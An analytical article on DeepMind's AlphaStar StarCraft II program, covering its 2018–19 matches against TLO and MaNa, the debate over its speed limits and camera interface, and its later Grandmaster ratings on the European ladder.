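# AlphaStar's 10–1 result against TLO and MaNa in January 2019, and the forecasts of professional-level StarCraft AI

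## The eleven games and what the score can show

In December 2018 AlphaStar, a program made by DeepMind, Alphabet's artificial intelligence company in London, beat two professional players of the video game StarCraft II, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each. DeepMind announced the results on 24 January 2019. During the announcement MaNa played a different version of the program live and won, making the total 10–1 to AlphaStar.

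### The game

StarCraft II is a real-time strategy game made by Blizzard Entertainment. In the usual competitive format, two players start at separate points on a map, each with a main building and a few workers. The workers gather resources, which the player spends on buildings, more workers and an army. A player wins by destroying all the opponent's buildings or, far more often among professionals, when the opponent concedes. Each player picks one of three races, Protoss, Terran or Zerg, whose workers, buildings and armies differ so much that most professionals specialise in one. The races can be paired in six ways, including matches between two players of the same race, and a specialist still has to know how to fight all three races.

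Players see only what is near their own units and buildings, a rule known as fog of war, so they send out scouts and guess at the rest. A human also has to move a camera around the map, because the screen shows only a small part of it at a time. Macro is the management of economy and production, and micro is the control of individual units in combat, such as pulling a damaged unit out of range before it dies. Both require actions, and the usual measure of a player's speed is actions per minute (APM). Professionals make more than 300, according to Scientific American. The game's public online ranking system, the ladder, gives every player a match-making rating (MMR), an estimate of skill much like a chess rating. The ladder's top league, Grandmaster, has about 200 players in each region.

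AI researchers had run StarCraft competitions between programs for about a decade before the match, and the programs remained well below professional standard. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the company's own account of the project, gives several reasons for the difficulty. StarCraft players act continuously on partial information, whereas chess players see the whole board and take turns. A player may lose in the fifteenth minute because of a poor economic decision in the second. No single strategy is best. As in rock-paper-scissors, each loses to some other, so a program that improves against one style of opponent can get worse against another. Each order also combines units, a command and a target, which in DeepMind's encoding gives an average of about 10^26 legal actions at every time step, compared with a few dozen legal moves in a typical chess position. Earlier programs had relied on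 hand-written rules, simplified maps or abilities that no human has. Stokel-Walker (2019), in *DeepMind AI thrashes human professionals at video game StarCraft II*, quoted Niels Justesen of the IT University of Copenhagen, who had not expected such a result because earlier systems that learned the whole game from data were "very far from human level".

DeepMind trained AlphaStar in two stages. A neural network first learned to imitate human play from anonymised replays released by Blizzard. This network beat the game's built-in "Elite" opponent, which plays at about the level of a human in the ladder's middling Gold league, in 95% of games. DeepMind then used copies of the network to start the AlphaStar League, in which many versions of the program, called agents, played one another for 14 days. Reinforcement learning adjusted each agent after its games to make it win more often. New agents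 branched off from existing ones, and frozen copies of older agents stayed in the league as opponents so that new agents would keep the ability to beat old strategies. Agents also had different goals, such as beating a particular rival, or beating the whole field while building more of a particular unit. Each agent experienced up to 200 years of play, or about ten million games at ten minutes each. DeepMind calculated which mixture of agents was hardest for any other agent in the league to exploit, and chose agents for the matches from that mixture.

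### December and January

The public had little sign that a match was close. On 3 November 2018, at Blizzard's annual convention, someone asked the DeepMind researcher Oriol Vinyals whether people could play against the program that day, and he said it was still a bit early in the research. The first match took place less than six weeks later, on 12 December, according to Rick Korzekwa's *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (2019), a study for the research group AI Impacts.

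The opponent was TLO, a German professional whom Stokel-Walker listed as 44th in the world. TLO specialises in Zerg, but he had to play Protoss because AlphaStar could play only as Protoss and against Protoss. Synced's *GG! DeepMind Struts Its StarCraft Strength; Humans Strike Back* (2019) reports that he prepared with about a hundred games and rated his own Protoss "not pro level", though still within the top percentile of all players. DeepMind described him as a Grandmaster-level Protoss player, which is consistent with his own rating because many professionals are better than most players at that very high level. He still expected to win. The pseudonymous writer gwern, who took notes during the broadcast, recorded a quick attack from a single base in the first game, after TLO had raided AlphaStar's workers. AlphaStar then won with Carriers, which are large warships, and won the third game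 with an army made up very heavily of Disruptors, an explosive unit that most players build in small numbers. AlphaStar won all five games.

DeepMind then trained its agents for another week, and on 19 December five of them played MaNa, TLO's team-mate at the professional club Team Liquid. MaNa, a Polish Protoss specialist, also lost all five games. Stokel-Walker reported that he was ranked 13th in the world, DeepMind counted him among the ten strongest Protoss players, and he had won two major tournaments, according to Engadget's *DeepMind AI AlphaStar goes 10-1 against top 'StarCraft II' pros* (2019).

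The fourth of them became the best known. MaNa had built his army around Immortals, heavy walking units that in games between humans reliably beat Stalkers, the lighter ranged unit on which AlphaStar relied almost entirely. On unit types alone, he should have won the decisive battle. AlphaStar divided its Stalkers into groups and attacked from several sides at once, across an area too wide to fit on one screen. Stalkers can be upgraded to teleport a short distance, and AlphaStar used this to pull damaged ones out of the fight one by one and return them to it elsewhere. MaNa's Immortals killed too few of them, and he lost the army and the game. Synced called AlphaStar's control of its Stalkers superhuman, and the main dispute about the match became whether a human could have won the same battle with the same units.

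For five weeks nobody outside the project heard about the matches. WIRED's *DeepMind Beats Pros at StarCraft in Another Triumph for Bots* describes a result reached "quietly" in London and then revealed in a three-hour YouTube stream. Stokel-Walker puts the audience at more than 55,000. Commentators discussed some of the recorded games with the two players, and DeepMind released replay files for all of them. Near the end of the stream, MaNa played one more game live.

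MaNa's opponent in January was a new agent. In December, AlphaStar had used a raw interface that listed every visible unit on the map at once, with its attributes. Fog of war still applied, but the agents never had to move a camera. The January agent used a camera interface, which limited it to about one screen of the map at a time. The agent had trained for seven days, and DeepMind had not yet tested it against a professional.

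The agent began well, getting its Oracles, fast flying units that kill workers, into MaNa's base and building the larger economy. MaNa had copied the December agents by producing more workers than professionals usually consider useful, which softened his losses. He then loaded Immortals into a Warp Prism, a flying transport, and dropped them at the edge of the agent's base. The agent brought its whole army home. MaNa picked the Immortals up, flew out of reach, and returned once the army had left, and the army turned back again. A few Stalkers left on guard would have blunted the raids, as would a Phoenix, a fighter that can chase down a transport. The agent instead kept its Stalkers together and went on building Oracles, which cannot shoot at flying units. The raids gave MaNa time to assemble a stronger army with better weapons, and when he marched it across the map, the agent had only basic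 units to meet it. Synced reported that AlphaStar had repeatedly made the same mistake. Korzekwa wrote of a "blatant failure" to manage units sensibly.

### The conditions of play

DeepMind announced that the December matches took place under "professional match conditions" and "without any game restrictions". On one reading the wording is fair, because much earlier research had used simplified versions of the game, while AlphaStar played a complete one, with the full economy, the whole Protoss arsenal and fog of war, on a map from the competitive ladder. DeepMind had also capped how fast the agents could act. But a professional would not have considered the event a normal match, and The Escapist's column objected that the humans had faced many restrictions.

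All eleven games were Protoss against Protoss on one map, Catalyst. Professionals play a series across several maps and face all three races over a season. The restriction did not handicap MaNa much, since he is a Protoss player and knew the map. But the agents had trained only on that map and pairing, so a win there is evidence about one of the six pairings. DeepMind said it had chosen a single race to save training time and reduce the variance of its results. It also said the same training would work for any race, but it had not shown this in January 2019.

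The players also had to use version 4.6.2 of the game, which Synced called relatively old. Blizzard regularly changes the strength of units, and professionals practise on the current version, so some of their recent preparation did not apply. The disadvantage was probably small compared with TLO's change of race.

A bigger departure from normal play was that the professionals met a different agent in every game. In an ordinary series, a player who loses the first game has at least learned something about the opponent. TLO and MaNa could use little of what they learned, because the next agent might favour different units and a different plan. DeepMind had a principled reason for changing agents. When a game has no single best strategy, the strongest way to play is to vary, and AlphaStar varied by using a mixture of agents from its league. A human professional also varies, but has habits that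 an opponent can study beforehand. TLO and MaNa had no AlphaStar games to study, although AlphaStar had learned from a large stock of human games. *Have Hope, Humanity* (Newcomb, 2019) reproduced a message in which TLO defended his team-mate by saying that it was very difficult to play an opponent so unlike a human without any previous experience of it.

Scientific American later described the December matches as "laboratory-based test games", which is more accurate than DeepMind's wording. DeepMind moved partway toward that description in October, in a second announcement with the same main title. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) reported that a later version had reached Grandmaster on the ladder, and called the January program "a preliminary version". It also reused the phrase "without any game restrictions", this time for what it called a much greater challenge.

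### One score from two systems

Most reports added the eleven games together. Engadget put 10–1 in its headline, Newcomb's had the humans going one for eleven, and The Next Web's *How DeepMind's AI defeated top players at StarCraft II* (2019) described a bot that had lost a single live match after a string of wins. The total is correct, but no single system has that record. Agents using the raw interface won all ten of their games, and the agent using the camera interface lost the only one it played. DeepMind had some reason to consider the camera version almost as strong, since it rated that version above 7,000 MMR on an internal leaderboard. But the rating came from DeepMind's own testing, and the camera version had not played a professional before the live game.

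The ten wins combine a series by weaker agents against TLO with one by much stronger agents against MaNa. Korzekwa found that agents of the generation that beat TLO lost 94% of their league games against the agents that beat MaNa. TLO was also playing his second-best race, while MaNa specialized in the race he played.

The figures in the table concern AlphaStar's true win rate, meaning the share of games it would win if the same match-up went on for hundreds of games. They are the author's own calculations and assume that the games were independent. If the true win rate is p, the chance of five straight wins is p^5. The lowest p that gives this run at least a 5% chance is the fifth root of 0.05, or about 0.55. The one-sided 95% test rejects any lower rate. For ten straight wins, the lowest rate is the tenth root of 0.05, or about 0.74.

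| Games | Interface | AlphaStar's score | True win rates compatible with the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLO, 12 December 2018 | raw | 5–0 | about 55% or higher |
| MaNa, 19 December 2018 | raw | 5–0 | about 55% or higher |
| Both December series | raw | 10–0 | about 74% or higher |
| MaNa, 24 January 2019 | camera | 0–1 | 95% or lower |
| All eleven | both | 10–1 | about 64% or higher |

MaNa's December row matters most for the claim about professional level, because TLO did not rate his own Protoss as professional. Even the lower limit in that row is a strong result, since a player who wins 55% of games against the world's number 13 is a professional by any ordinary standard. Two equal players would produce a 5–0 in a given direction only once in 32 series, so luck is a poor explanation of the December score. But five games are too few to distinguish a slight edge from complete dominance.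 DeepMind wrote that AlphaStar had beaten MaNa "decisively", which is accurate about the score but a guess about the underlying difference in strength.

Pooling the two December series raises the limit to 74%, and the calculation remains valid even though the agent changed from game to game. If the chance of winning differs between games, the limit applies to the average chance, because the product of ten unequal chances is never more than the tenth power of their average. But that average covers two generations of agents and two very different opponents, so it isn't a useful estimate for either series.

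Independence is the weaker assumption. MaNa played his five games against agents from a single league, all unfamiliar to him in similar ways. A wrong idea of how such an opponent behaves could have lost him several games at once, in which case the five games provide less information than five independent trials would. The true limit is then below 55%, by an amount that can't be calculated from the score.

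The live game alone is weak evidence of the agent's strength. An agent with an 80% win rate against MaNa would still lose one game in five to him, and the single defeat rules out only win rates above 95%. It also doesn't prove that the camera agent was weaker than the December ones. If all six of MaNa's opponents had been equally strong and he had won exactly one game, that win would have fallen on the live game one time in six. The way he won is more informative. MaNa's raids worked every time he flew back, and Korzekwa observed that professionals do not win tournament matches by repeatedly leading an opponent into the same obvious mistake.

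## Speed and camera: the replay data, the players and DeepMind's account

DeepMind and Blizzard announced their StarCraft II project in November 2016 and early on promised a contest on human terms. In Inven Global's interview *DeepMind wishes to advance AI to the next level with StarCraft 2*, Blizzard's lead producer Chris Sigaty said, "Our goal is to set DeepMind and humans under the same conditions." He wanted the program to take all its information from the screen and to select units by dragging a cursor, as a person does with a mouse. Oriol Vinyals of DeepMind went further, saying that because the program would learn by imitating people, "there is no way the agent can do what humans cannot". His argument applies only to imitation. AlphaStar's second stage of training rewarded winning, and reinforcement learning strengthens whatever wins games, including abilities that no human has.

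### DeepMind's case

During the broadcast of 24 January 2019, David Silver, who led the project with Vinyals, discussed the zoomed-out view that the raw interface gave AlphaStar and called its reaction time of about 350 milliseconds "on the slow side of human players", according to Synced. GamesBeat quoted him as saying that AlphaStar used "considerably fewer APMs than a human pro", which he took as a sign that fast clicking wasn't winning the games. According to The Verge's *DeepMind’s AI agents conquer human pros at StarCraft II*, DeepMind's researchers also said that seeing the whole map gave no real advantage, because the agent attended to only one part of it at a time.

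DeepMind published its figures the same day. AlphaStar averaged 277 APM over the ten December games, against 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. It took an average of 350 milliseconds to act on an observation, and it "switched context" about 30 times a minute, roughly as often as the two players did. DeepMind also cited the camera agent's internal rating, which nearly matched that of a second new agent trained against the same league with the raw interface. DeepMind concluded from this evidence that AlphaStar had won through "superior macro and micro-strategic decision-making" rather than click rate, reaction time or the raw interface.

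On 29 January DeepMind clarified its APM graph. It said TLO's figure was so high because he used rapid-fire hot-keys, which repeat a command while the key is held down, and key bindings that add units to control groups (sets of units selected with one key) or remove them. DeepMind also acknowledged that AlphaStar's bursts of effective APM, which leaves out repeated and pointless actions, were sometimes higher than either player's.

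The clarification did not change the conclusion, but it weakened the argument for it. Without TLO, the comparison is between AlphaStar's average of 277 actions per minute (APM) and MaNa's 390. A whole-game average is also a poor measure of speed, because fights last only seconds. Ten bursts of 50 actions in a ten-minute game add only 50 APM to the average, but they may decide the game.

### What the speed limits allowed

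Vinyals and Silver, joined by TLO and MaNa, answered questions on Reddit the day after the broadcast, and Vinyals disclosed the limits on AlphaStar's speed. DeepMind had based the limits on human statistics, after consulting TLO and Blizzard, and the system ignored any action above them. Each limit was a maximum rate over a set period, so multiplying the rate by the length of the period gives the number of actions allowed.

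| Period | Maximum average rate | Actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 600 APM | 50 |
| 15 seconds | 400 APM | 100 |
| 30 seconds | 320 APM | 160 |
| 60 seconds | 300 APM | 300 |

None of these limits controls how actions are spaced within five seconds. An agent could take all 50 actions in one second, a momentary rate of 3,000 APM, if it did nothing for the next four. Ars Technica, as quoted in Slashdot's *Can DeepMind's AI Really Beat Human Starcraft II Champions?*, made the same calculation and pointed out that the limits also allowed 15 actions a second for three seconds. After the first five seconds, an agent could take another 50 actions before the 15-second limit stopped it.

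AlphaStar was probably slower than its limits allowed. Silver said on Reddit that the neural network took about 50 milliseconds to compute an action. If it computed actions one after another, it could take about 20 a second, or 1,200 APM, which is twice the 600 APM in the table. At that rate, it would use up its five-second allowance in two and a half seconds.

The game's own display sometimes showed AlphaStar at 900 or even 1,500 APM, more than the limits seemed to permit. The machine learning researcher Alex Irpan (2019), in *An Overdue Post on AlphaStar, Part 2*, put MaNa's bursts at roughly 700. Vinyals explained that Blizzard's counter gives some actions extra weight, while DeepMind's limits applied to actions as counted by PySC2, the software through which the agent played. So a reading of 1,500 does not show that the cap failed. A display that averaged over less than five seconds would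 also exceed 600 whenever the agent bunched its actions.

Silver's explanation of the reaction time also relies on an average, which doesn't rule out superhuman reactions at particular moments. The network chose how long to wait between observations, and the wait averaged 250 milliseconds. Computing an action took another 50 milliseconds and communicating with the game 50 more, for a total of 350. But when something happened just before an observation, AlphaStar could respond in about 100 milliseconds, because only the last two steps remained.

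### Korzekwa's replay study

Korzekwa tried to settle the speed question with the replay files, which record every command a player gives. The second game against MaNa shows why the raw APM figures are misleading. MaNa had a higher average than AlphaStar (270 APM to 180) and a higher five-second peak (615 to 495). But MaNa reached his peak early in the game by switching back and forth between his workers and his main building without giving either a new order. AlphaStar reached its peak in the fight that probably decided the game, while moving units into MaNa's base, concentrating fire on the most vulnerable defenders and lifting others off the ground to disable them.

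Korzekwa also tried adding useless commands to his own play, which raised his average from 50 APM to 130. He did about as well against the built-in opponent as before, though he hadn't kept up the extra commands during fights.

To find out how fast humans are in combat, he asked StarCraft players on Reddit to name exceptionally fast professionals and collected 51 tournament replays that included them. He discarded replays that were too old to open or that repeated players, maps or race pairings, which left 15. For each player he noted the three highest peaks in speed, measured in five-second bins, and watched the replay to judge whether the player was mainly fighting at the time. He then added more five-second stretches of combat, and did the same for MaNa's five December games.

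The professionals often reached 550 to 600 APM outside combat. In combat their peaks were mostly between 200 and 350, or about 17 to 29 actions in five seconds. A few peaks were much higher, but those seemed to include production orders and repeated clicks. Korzekwa was not confident that anyone had exceeded 400 to 450 APM in pure combat. One player won a tournament game with a combat peak of only 215.

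AlphaStar averaged more than 400 APM over five seconds of combat in 14 cases, and in six cases it stayed above 500 for longer than five seconds. Its lowest peak in any win against MaNa was just under 500 APM, or about 41 actions in five seconds. Korzekwa saw no wasted clicks or misses in these bursts. He concluded that AlphaStar had probably won through speed, but warned that this was harder to prove than many critics assumed.

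He acknowledged several weaknesses in his method. He chose the players from suggestions by a few Reddit users. He judged by eye what counted as combat and did not consider himself an expert on the game. His software seemed to misplace events by a few seconds, which is a serious error with five-second bins, and the choice of five seconds was somewhat arbitrary. The human games also covered several race pairings, while AlphaStar's were all Protoss against Protoss.

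These problems make the exact figures unreliable, but they probably don't account for the whole gap. Production orders and repeated clicks made the fastest humans look faster in combat than they were, so removing them would widen the gap. The five-second bins also hide the shorter bursts that DeepMind's limits allowed. We can't determine from the study how many games AlphaStar would have won at human speed.

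A former semi-professional player, commenting on Korzekwa's study on the forum LessWrong, called the debate about APM misguided because skill at StarCraft is the ability to work out the right actions very quickly. Irpan made a related point in DeepMind's favour. Older StarCraft programs used thousands of APM and were nowhere near professional level, and he was impressed by AlphaStar's judgement of when to attack and when to retreat. I think speed without good decisions would not have beaten MaNa, but that doesn't establish DeepMind's stronger claim that speed was not a reason for the result.

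### The argument about imitated clicking

Aleksi Pietikäinen wrote the best-known criticism of DeepMind's account, an essay that Boing Boing quoted at length. He argued that AlphaStar had played with superhuman speed and precision, and that DeepMind had failed to restrict it to what humans can physically do and most likely knew this. According to a reader's summary under Young's *AI Hasn’t Really Mastered StarCraft II*, he compared AlphaStar with Serral, a professional known for his speed, and said it could take two or three times as many actions in fights.

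Human players constantly make needless clicks, and Pietikäinen suspected that AlphaStar had picked up the habit from their games. Under a strict limit, it would have wasted much of its allowance on these clicks and had too little left for fighting. DeepMind would then have had to loosen the limit, and the agent could have used the extra actions for superhuman control in battle.

Some of what Vinyals said on Reddit fits this conjecture. He confirmed that the agents repeated movement orders needlessly and that this probably came from imitation. He also said that early agents trained with very low APM "did not micro at all". But neither remark shows why DeepMind chose the limits it did, and Vinyals himself said they came from human data. Other remedies were also available, such as a small penalty for every click or removing useless clicks from the training games. Later that year, DeepMind (2019)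 reported strong results under tighter limits agreed with TLO, which counts against the claim that DeepMind was unable to impose a stricter limit.

The charge of dishonesty is also too strong for the evidence. Irpan thought everything DeepMind said about APM was true, but that viewers had taken it as an implicit promise that AlphaStar would play like a very good human. They felt cheated when it didn't. DeepMind can fairly be blamed for encouraging that impression with average APM figures, although Vinyals disclosed the actual limits a day later.

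### What the players thought

MaNa wrote on Reddit that AlphaStar's best quality was its unit control and that it had won whenever the two sides had similar numbers of units. He attributed its victories to mechanics because, in his view, the games had involved few crucial decisions. He had already said after the matches that no human opponent would control Stalkers so well.

DeepMind, however, also quoted him as impressed by the agents' "advanced moves and different strategies", and he told the Reddit audience that his own lack of information had been AlphaStar's biggest advantage. When he saw several early troop-production buildings, he expected an all-out attack, as he would from a human. He defended too heavily and neglected his economy, while AlphaStar kept its own going behind the attack, so some of his trouble began before the fighting.

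TLO partly defended the cap. He agreed that bursts of APM might still be a problem, but pointed out that an agent that used up its actions on one fight might leave itself vulnerable elsewhere. He thought it was too early to tell, and that professionals would need to test the agents over a longer period. TLO was not a neutral judge of the limits, because he had advised DeepMind on them. But the trade-off he described is real, since two full bursts use up all the actions allowed in the 15-second period.

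### What the raw interface added

APM leaves out much of the work that AlphaStar avoided by using the raw interface. A human has to move the camera to a fight, find the right units in a crowd and click on them accurately. AlphaStar gave its orders using unit identifiers and coordinates, so it could not misclick. Korzekwa's software did not count camera movements, so his figures for the professionals omit some of their manual work.

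The interface also made cloaked units easier for AlphaStar to notice. To a human, they appear as a faint shimmer that is easy to miss. Vinyals said that DeepMind had first left the shimmer out, but later added a signal that marked any position with a cloaked unit. An agent still needed a detector before it could target the unit, but with the raw interface it could notice a shimmer anywhere in its field of vision. Irpan described a game in which MaNa sent cloaked Dark Templars towards AlphaStar. As soon as the Templars came into range, AlphaStar began building Observers, which can detect cloaked units. Irpan doubted that a human could have reacted so quickly.

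DeepMind's count of 30 context switches a minute does not resolve these points, because AlphaStar could switch between places while still receiving information about both, and without spending an action on the camera. A human who looks away from one fight to manage another loses sight of the first. The commentators considered AlphaStar's three-sided Stalker attack in MaNa's fourth game impossible for a human.

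Vinyals gave a practical reason for dropping the camera. A game took about 1,000 agent moves without camera movements and two to three times as many with them, so training with the camera required more computation. The difference also shows how much extra work the camera involves.

The comparison between DeepMind's two new agents is better evidence that the camera mattered little, since they were trained the same way with different interfaces. But DeepMind measured their strength against other AlphaStar agents. A camera agent could do well against them and still be vulnerable to something only a human would try.

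### Why the January agent lost

Korzekwa thought that the camera was one of two main causes of AlphaStar's loss in the live game. The agent had to remember what was happening off-screen, which the December agents could see directly. It seemed less able than they were to deal with events on opposite sides of the map, and less willing to split its forces. MaNa's Warp Prism raids may have been an example of this.

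In a passage quoted by Slashdot, Ars Technica was more doubtful that the camera directly explained why the agent failed to answer the raids, though it might have made the agent's production and unit control slightly worse throughout the game. The agent noticed the raids but lacked a sensible response. Ferenc Huszár, a machine learning researcher, also suspected in a comment reproduced by Packt Hub that the difference in view was not the fundamental problem.

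The other main cause Korzekwa gave for the defeat was that the January agent had trained only half as long as the agents that beat MaNa. He compared it with the much weaker agents that had beaten TLO. I find this comparison less convincing than it looks, because the agents that faced TLO had trained in a young league, while the January agent trained against much stronger opponents. DeepMind's own rating also put the January agent above MaNa after a week of training. Anyone who relies on that rating to show that the camera hardly mattered can't easily blame the defeat on a lack of training.

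The remaining possibility is that the weakness was already there in December and MaNa had not yet found it. TLO's remarks on Reddit support this. He said the agents he had seen up to then often pulled back a large part of their army to deal with a small raid, and had more trouble with several tasks at once than he had expected. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech told The Verge that the learned strategy was "brittle" and failed when a human forced it into unfamiliar situations. League training could easily leave such a weakness, because agents learn to resist only the tactics that other agents use against them.

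But the December agents were not all alike. A viewer who studied the replay of MaNa's fifth game reported that AlphaStar had used a Phoenix against his Warp Prism, which the January agent failed to do. Stokel-Walker also noted that the January agent played in a different style. So the flaw may have been common among the agents but not universal, and MaNa may have been lucky to face an agent that had it, as well as clever to exploit it.

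When asked on Reddit about the defeat, Silver said it was hard to explain any single win or loss. MaNa seemed to have found a weakness, but Silver could not say whether it came from the camera, the shorter training, different opponents in training or something else. I think the most likely immediate cause is an existing weakness in handling raids, because it explains the repeated mistake and matches what TLO had already seen. The camera may well have made that weakness worse. DeepMind could have tested this by letting MaNa try the same raids on the raw-interface agent it had trained alongside the camera agent, but it reported no such game.

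## The blind test on the public ladder and what followed

In July 2019, players on StarCraft II's European ladder could opt in to being matched against AlphaStar, and most did. It played under anonymous accounts, so they would not know when they were facing it. David Silver explained why in Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*: "We wanted this to be like a blind experiment."

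Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) published the results in *Nature* on 30 October. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* describes a retrained program that played all three races, and covers the ten December wins in one short paragraph.

### The retrained program

DeepMind again began by training new agents to imitate human play, first on 971,000 replays by players in the top 22% of the ladder and then on 16,000 winning games by players rated above 6,200. It used one neural network per race at each stage of the test, rather than changing agents from game to game as it had before, so each rating is for a single program.

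The new league was also better suited to finding weaknesses like the one MaNa had exploited. Each race had one main agent, trained to beat every other agent, and three exploiters. One exploiter trained against the main agents to expose their flaws. The other two trained to find strategies that would beat the whole league, even if they were easy to counter.

The main agents played about half of their games against past members of the league, and faced the hardest to beat most often. If an agent beats an opponent with probability x, that opponent's weight in the draw is (1 − x)^p, so an opponent it always beats is never drawn. A higher p favours difficult opponents more strongly. With p = 1, an opponent the agent beats half the time is drawn five times as often as one it beats nine times in ten.

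In Rock Paper Shotgun's *I spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft*, TLO showed the reporter one effect of this training. In a sample match, AlphaStar left a gap in a defensive wall of buildings and plugged it with a single unit. Oriol Vinyals gave the exploiters much of the credit, since an exploiter would probably have sneaked through an imperfect wall.

### The new limits on speed

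The agents could take at most 22 non-duplicate actions in any five seconds, a limit that DeepMind set with TLO. One action covers selecting units, choosing a command and picking a target, which the game's counter can record as three, according to DeepMind. Moving the camera also counts as an action. The December agents could take 50 actions in five seconds, although DeepMind may have counted them differently.

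AlphaStar's average effective APM on the ladder was still slightly higher than that of human players with every race. With Protoss, for example, it averaged 187, compared with 165 for humans. Its peaks were lower. The Protoss agent never exceeded 587, while the human maximum was 1,814.

Rock Paper Shotgun pointed out that comparing peaks ignores how many actions humans waste. Effective APM leaves out some of this waste but evidently not all, since the highest figure for human Zerg players was 4,166, which would mean 69 useful actions a second. The figures also cover whole games, so they don't show who was faster in combat, where Korzekwa had found the December agents' advantage.

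In a separate experiment, Vinyals and colleagues tested how much the new agents depended on speed. They trained agents under different limits on how fast they could act, then rated them in games against other agents. Halving the limit lowered the rating only from 1,540 to 1,536, while cutting the limit to a tenth lowered the rating to 1,145. Doubling the limit also made the agents worse, at 1,411. The researchers suggested that the faster agents had spent their training perfecting micro instead of learning more varied strategies.

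TLO had noticed something similar. He told Rock Paper Shotgun that before the tighter limits AlphaStar's style was "a little bit degenerate", often relying on one favoured unit and one perfectly executed attack. The experiment involved only Protoss mirror matches on one map and no human opponents, so it can't show whether AlphaStar won the December games because of its speed. But it suggests that the ladder agents' wins weren't the result of DeepMind setting their limit slightly too high.

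### What AlphaStar could see and select

The new camera interface gave AlphaStar full details of enemy units only when they were in the camera's view. Elsewhere on the visible part of the map, it received only their owner, type and position, and nothing about cloaked units. AlphaStar could therefore no longer detect a cloaked unit's shimmer outside that view.

The camera restriction made the game harder. Agents trained only by imitation beat the built-in Elite opponent in 96% of games without the restriction and 87% with it. In January, DeepMind had cited the nearly equal ratings of two agents as evidence that the camera mattered little.

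But AlphaStar still did not look at a screen. It received lists of units and their attributes, including some that a human has to infer or remember, such as armour upgrades and the time before a unit can fire again. "It sees numbers," Vinyals told Rock Paper Shotgun. TLO said AlphaStar might work out that it had the advantage in a battle of 32 units against 31, though he considered such cases marginal. So the ladder version still fell short of the equal conditions that Blizzard's Chris Sigaty had promised.

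Vinyals also told Rock Paper Shotgun that AlphaStar could not act outside its camera view, but his own paper lists exceptions. AlphaStar could select any group of its units anywhere on the map, which humans can do less flexibly with control groups, and it could target distant locations more accurately than a human. Within the camera view, it targeted locations less precisely than a human, and Vinyals put its precision at about half the width of a mid-sized unit. So the complaint that AlphaStar had perfect aim no longer held for points on the ground. It still chose target units directly from a list, so it could not misclick and hit the wrong one.

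According to Vinyals and colleagues, AlphaStar rarely seemed to use these extra abilities because it had learned from humans, who lack them. They cite TLO, who found its control excellent but not beyond what a human could theoretically achieve. TLO was by then a co-author of the paper, so his assessment is not an independent check. But according to Scientific American, some ladder players watched replays of the suspicious accounts and saw actions that would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, for a human.

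### The 360 games

DeepMind tested AlphaStar at three stages of training. The supervised version, which had only imitated humans, played 30 games with each race. AlphaStar Mid, after 27 days in the league, played 60 with each, and AlphaStar Final, after 44 days, played 30 with each. The ladder's matchmaking system chose the opponents and maps.

AlphaStar played on four of the seven maps then in use. Blizzard had changed the selection a few weeks before the test, and DeepMind used the four maps that remained from the old selection instead of retraining. Four maps were an improvement on January's one, and human players may also exclude some maps, but AlphaStar never had to play on an unfamiliar one. David Churchill, a computer scientist who runs an annual StarCraft AI tournament and reviewed the Nature paper, said in Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Mastered Backgammon, Chess and Go. Now It Takes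 On StarCraft II* that AlphaStar needs training on every new map, while humans adapt much more quickly.

The secrecy failed after 50 games, when players noticed three accounts that had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period. DeepMind stopped the test of AlphaStar Mid while its rating was still rising and spread the final version's games over several accounts to make them harder to spot.

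Because of these extra accounts, DeepMind had to calculate the final ratings instead of reading them off the ladder. It used Blizzard's model, in which a player rated r beats a player rated s with probability of about Φ((r − s)/568), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A lead of 200 points, for example, gives a 64% chance of winning. DeepMind chose the rating that made each agent's results most likely. As a check, it applied the same method to TLO's last 200 matches and got 6,334, compared with the 6,336 that the ladder reported on average.

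The supervised version had an average rating of 3,699, above 84% of ranked players, and AlphaStar Mid reached the top 0.5%. AlphaStar Final won 61 of its 90 games. The last two columns of the table below are the author's calculations, based on about 90,000 ranked players in Europe and on Blizzard's model.

| Race | Games won | Rating (MMR) | Ranked players below it | Accounts above it in Europe | Chance of beating a player rated 7,000 |
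|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 25 of 30 | 6,275 | 99.93% | about 60 | 10% |
| Terran | 18 of 30 | 6,048 | 99.86% | about 125 | 5% |
| Zerg | 18 of 30 | 5,835 | 99.76% | about 215 | 2% |

All three ratings were at Grandmaster level, but they were imprecise. Blizzard and professional players had advised DeepMind that 60 games would be enough to estimate a rating to within 50 points. The final version played only 30 with each race, and under Blizzard's model the margin of error on 30 games is at least 250 points either way. This leaves some doubt about whether the Zerg agent was a Grandmaster, but it hardly affects the broader result, since even a rating 300 points lower would have put that agent in the top 0.5%.

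### Above 99.8%, and below the best

DeepMind said AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of players. Some reports instead put it in the top 0.15%, the average for the three races. Both figures compare it only with players active enough to have a league placement on the European server, most of whom play for fun. The figures exclude other regions, including South Korea's strong professional scene.

Percentiles also don't show how much skill varies at the top. The Protoss agent was less than a tenth of a percentage point from first place, yet under Blizzard's model it would win only one game in ten against a player rated 7,000. At that rate, it would win fewer than one best-of-five series in a hundred.

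Kahn (2019) reported in *Artificial Intelligence Can Now Beat Nearly Everyone at Video Game Starcraft 2* that Vinyals estimated between 50 and 100 players worldwide could still beat AlphaStar. The table roughly supports this estimate for Protoss, since some professionals have more than one account. The estimate looks low for Terran and Zerg, especially because the table covers only Europe.

Churchill told Smithsonian magazine that AlphaStar had beaten "low-tier professional human players" and compared them to NBA benchwarmers. He said AlphaStar had a long way to go before it could take on the LeBron James of StarCraft. He meant this to qualify DeepMind's achievement, but NBA benchwarmers are professionals, so he was also conceding that AlphaStar had reached the lower end of professional standard. The ratings support this assessment. The Protoss agent was within 60 points of TLO, while the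 Zerg agent was about 500 points below TLO.

AlphaStar made mistakes that a typical professional would not. TLO had seen it blow up its own units with area attacks. It lost one game to an army of only air units, and Joshua "RiSky" Hayward, Britain's top player, said it often failed to make the most efficient strategic decisions. *Brief Update on AlphaStar Predictions* (Irpan, 2019) described a rough consensus that AlphaStar had clear gaps in its knowledge of the game but could win anyway through very good mechanics. So the tighter limits had reduced, but not removed, the mechanical advantage that critics complained about in January.

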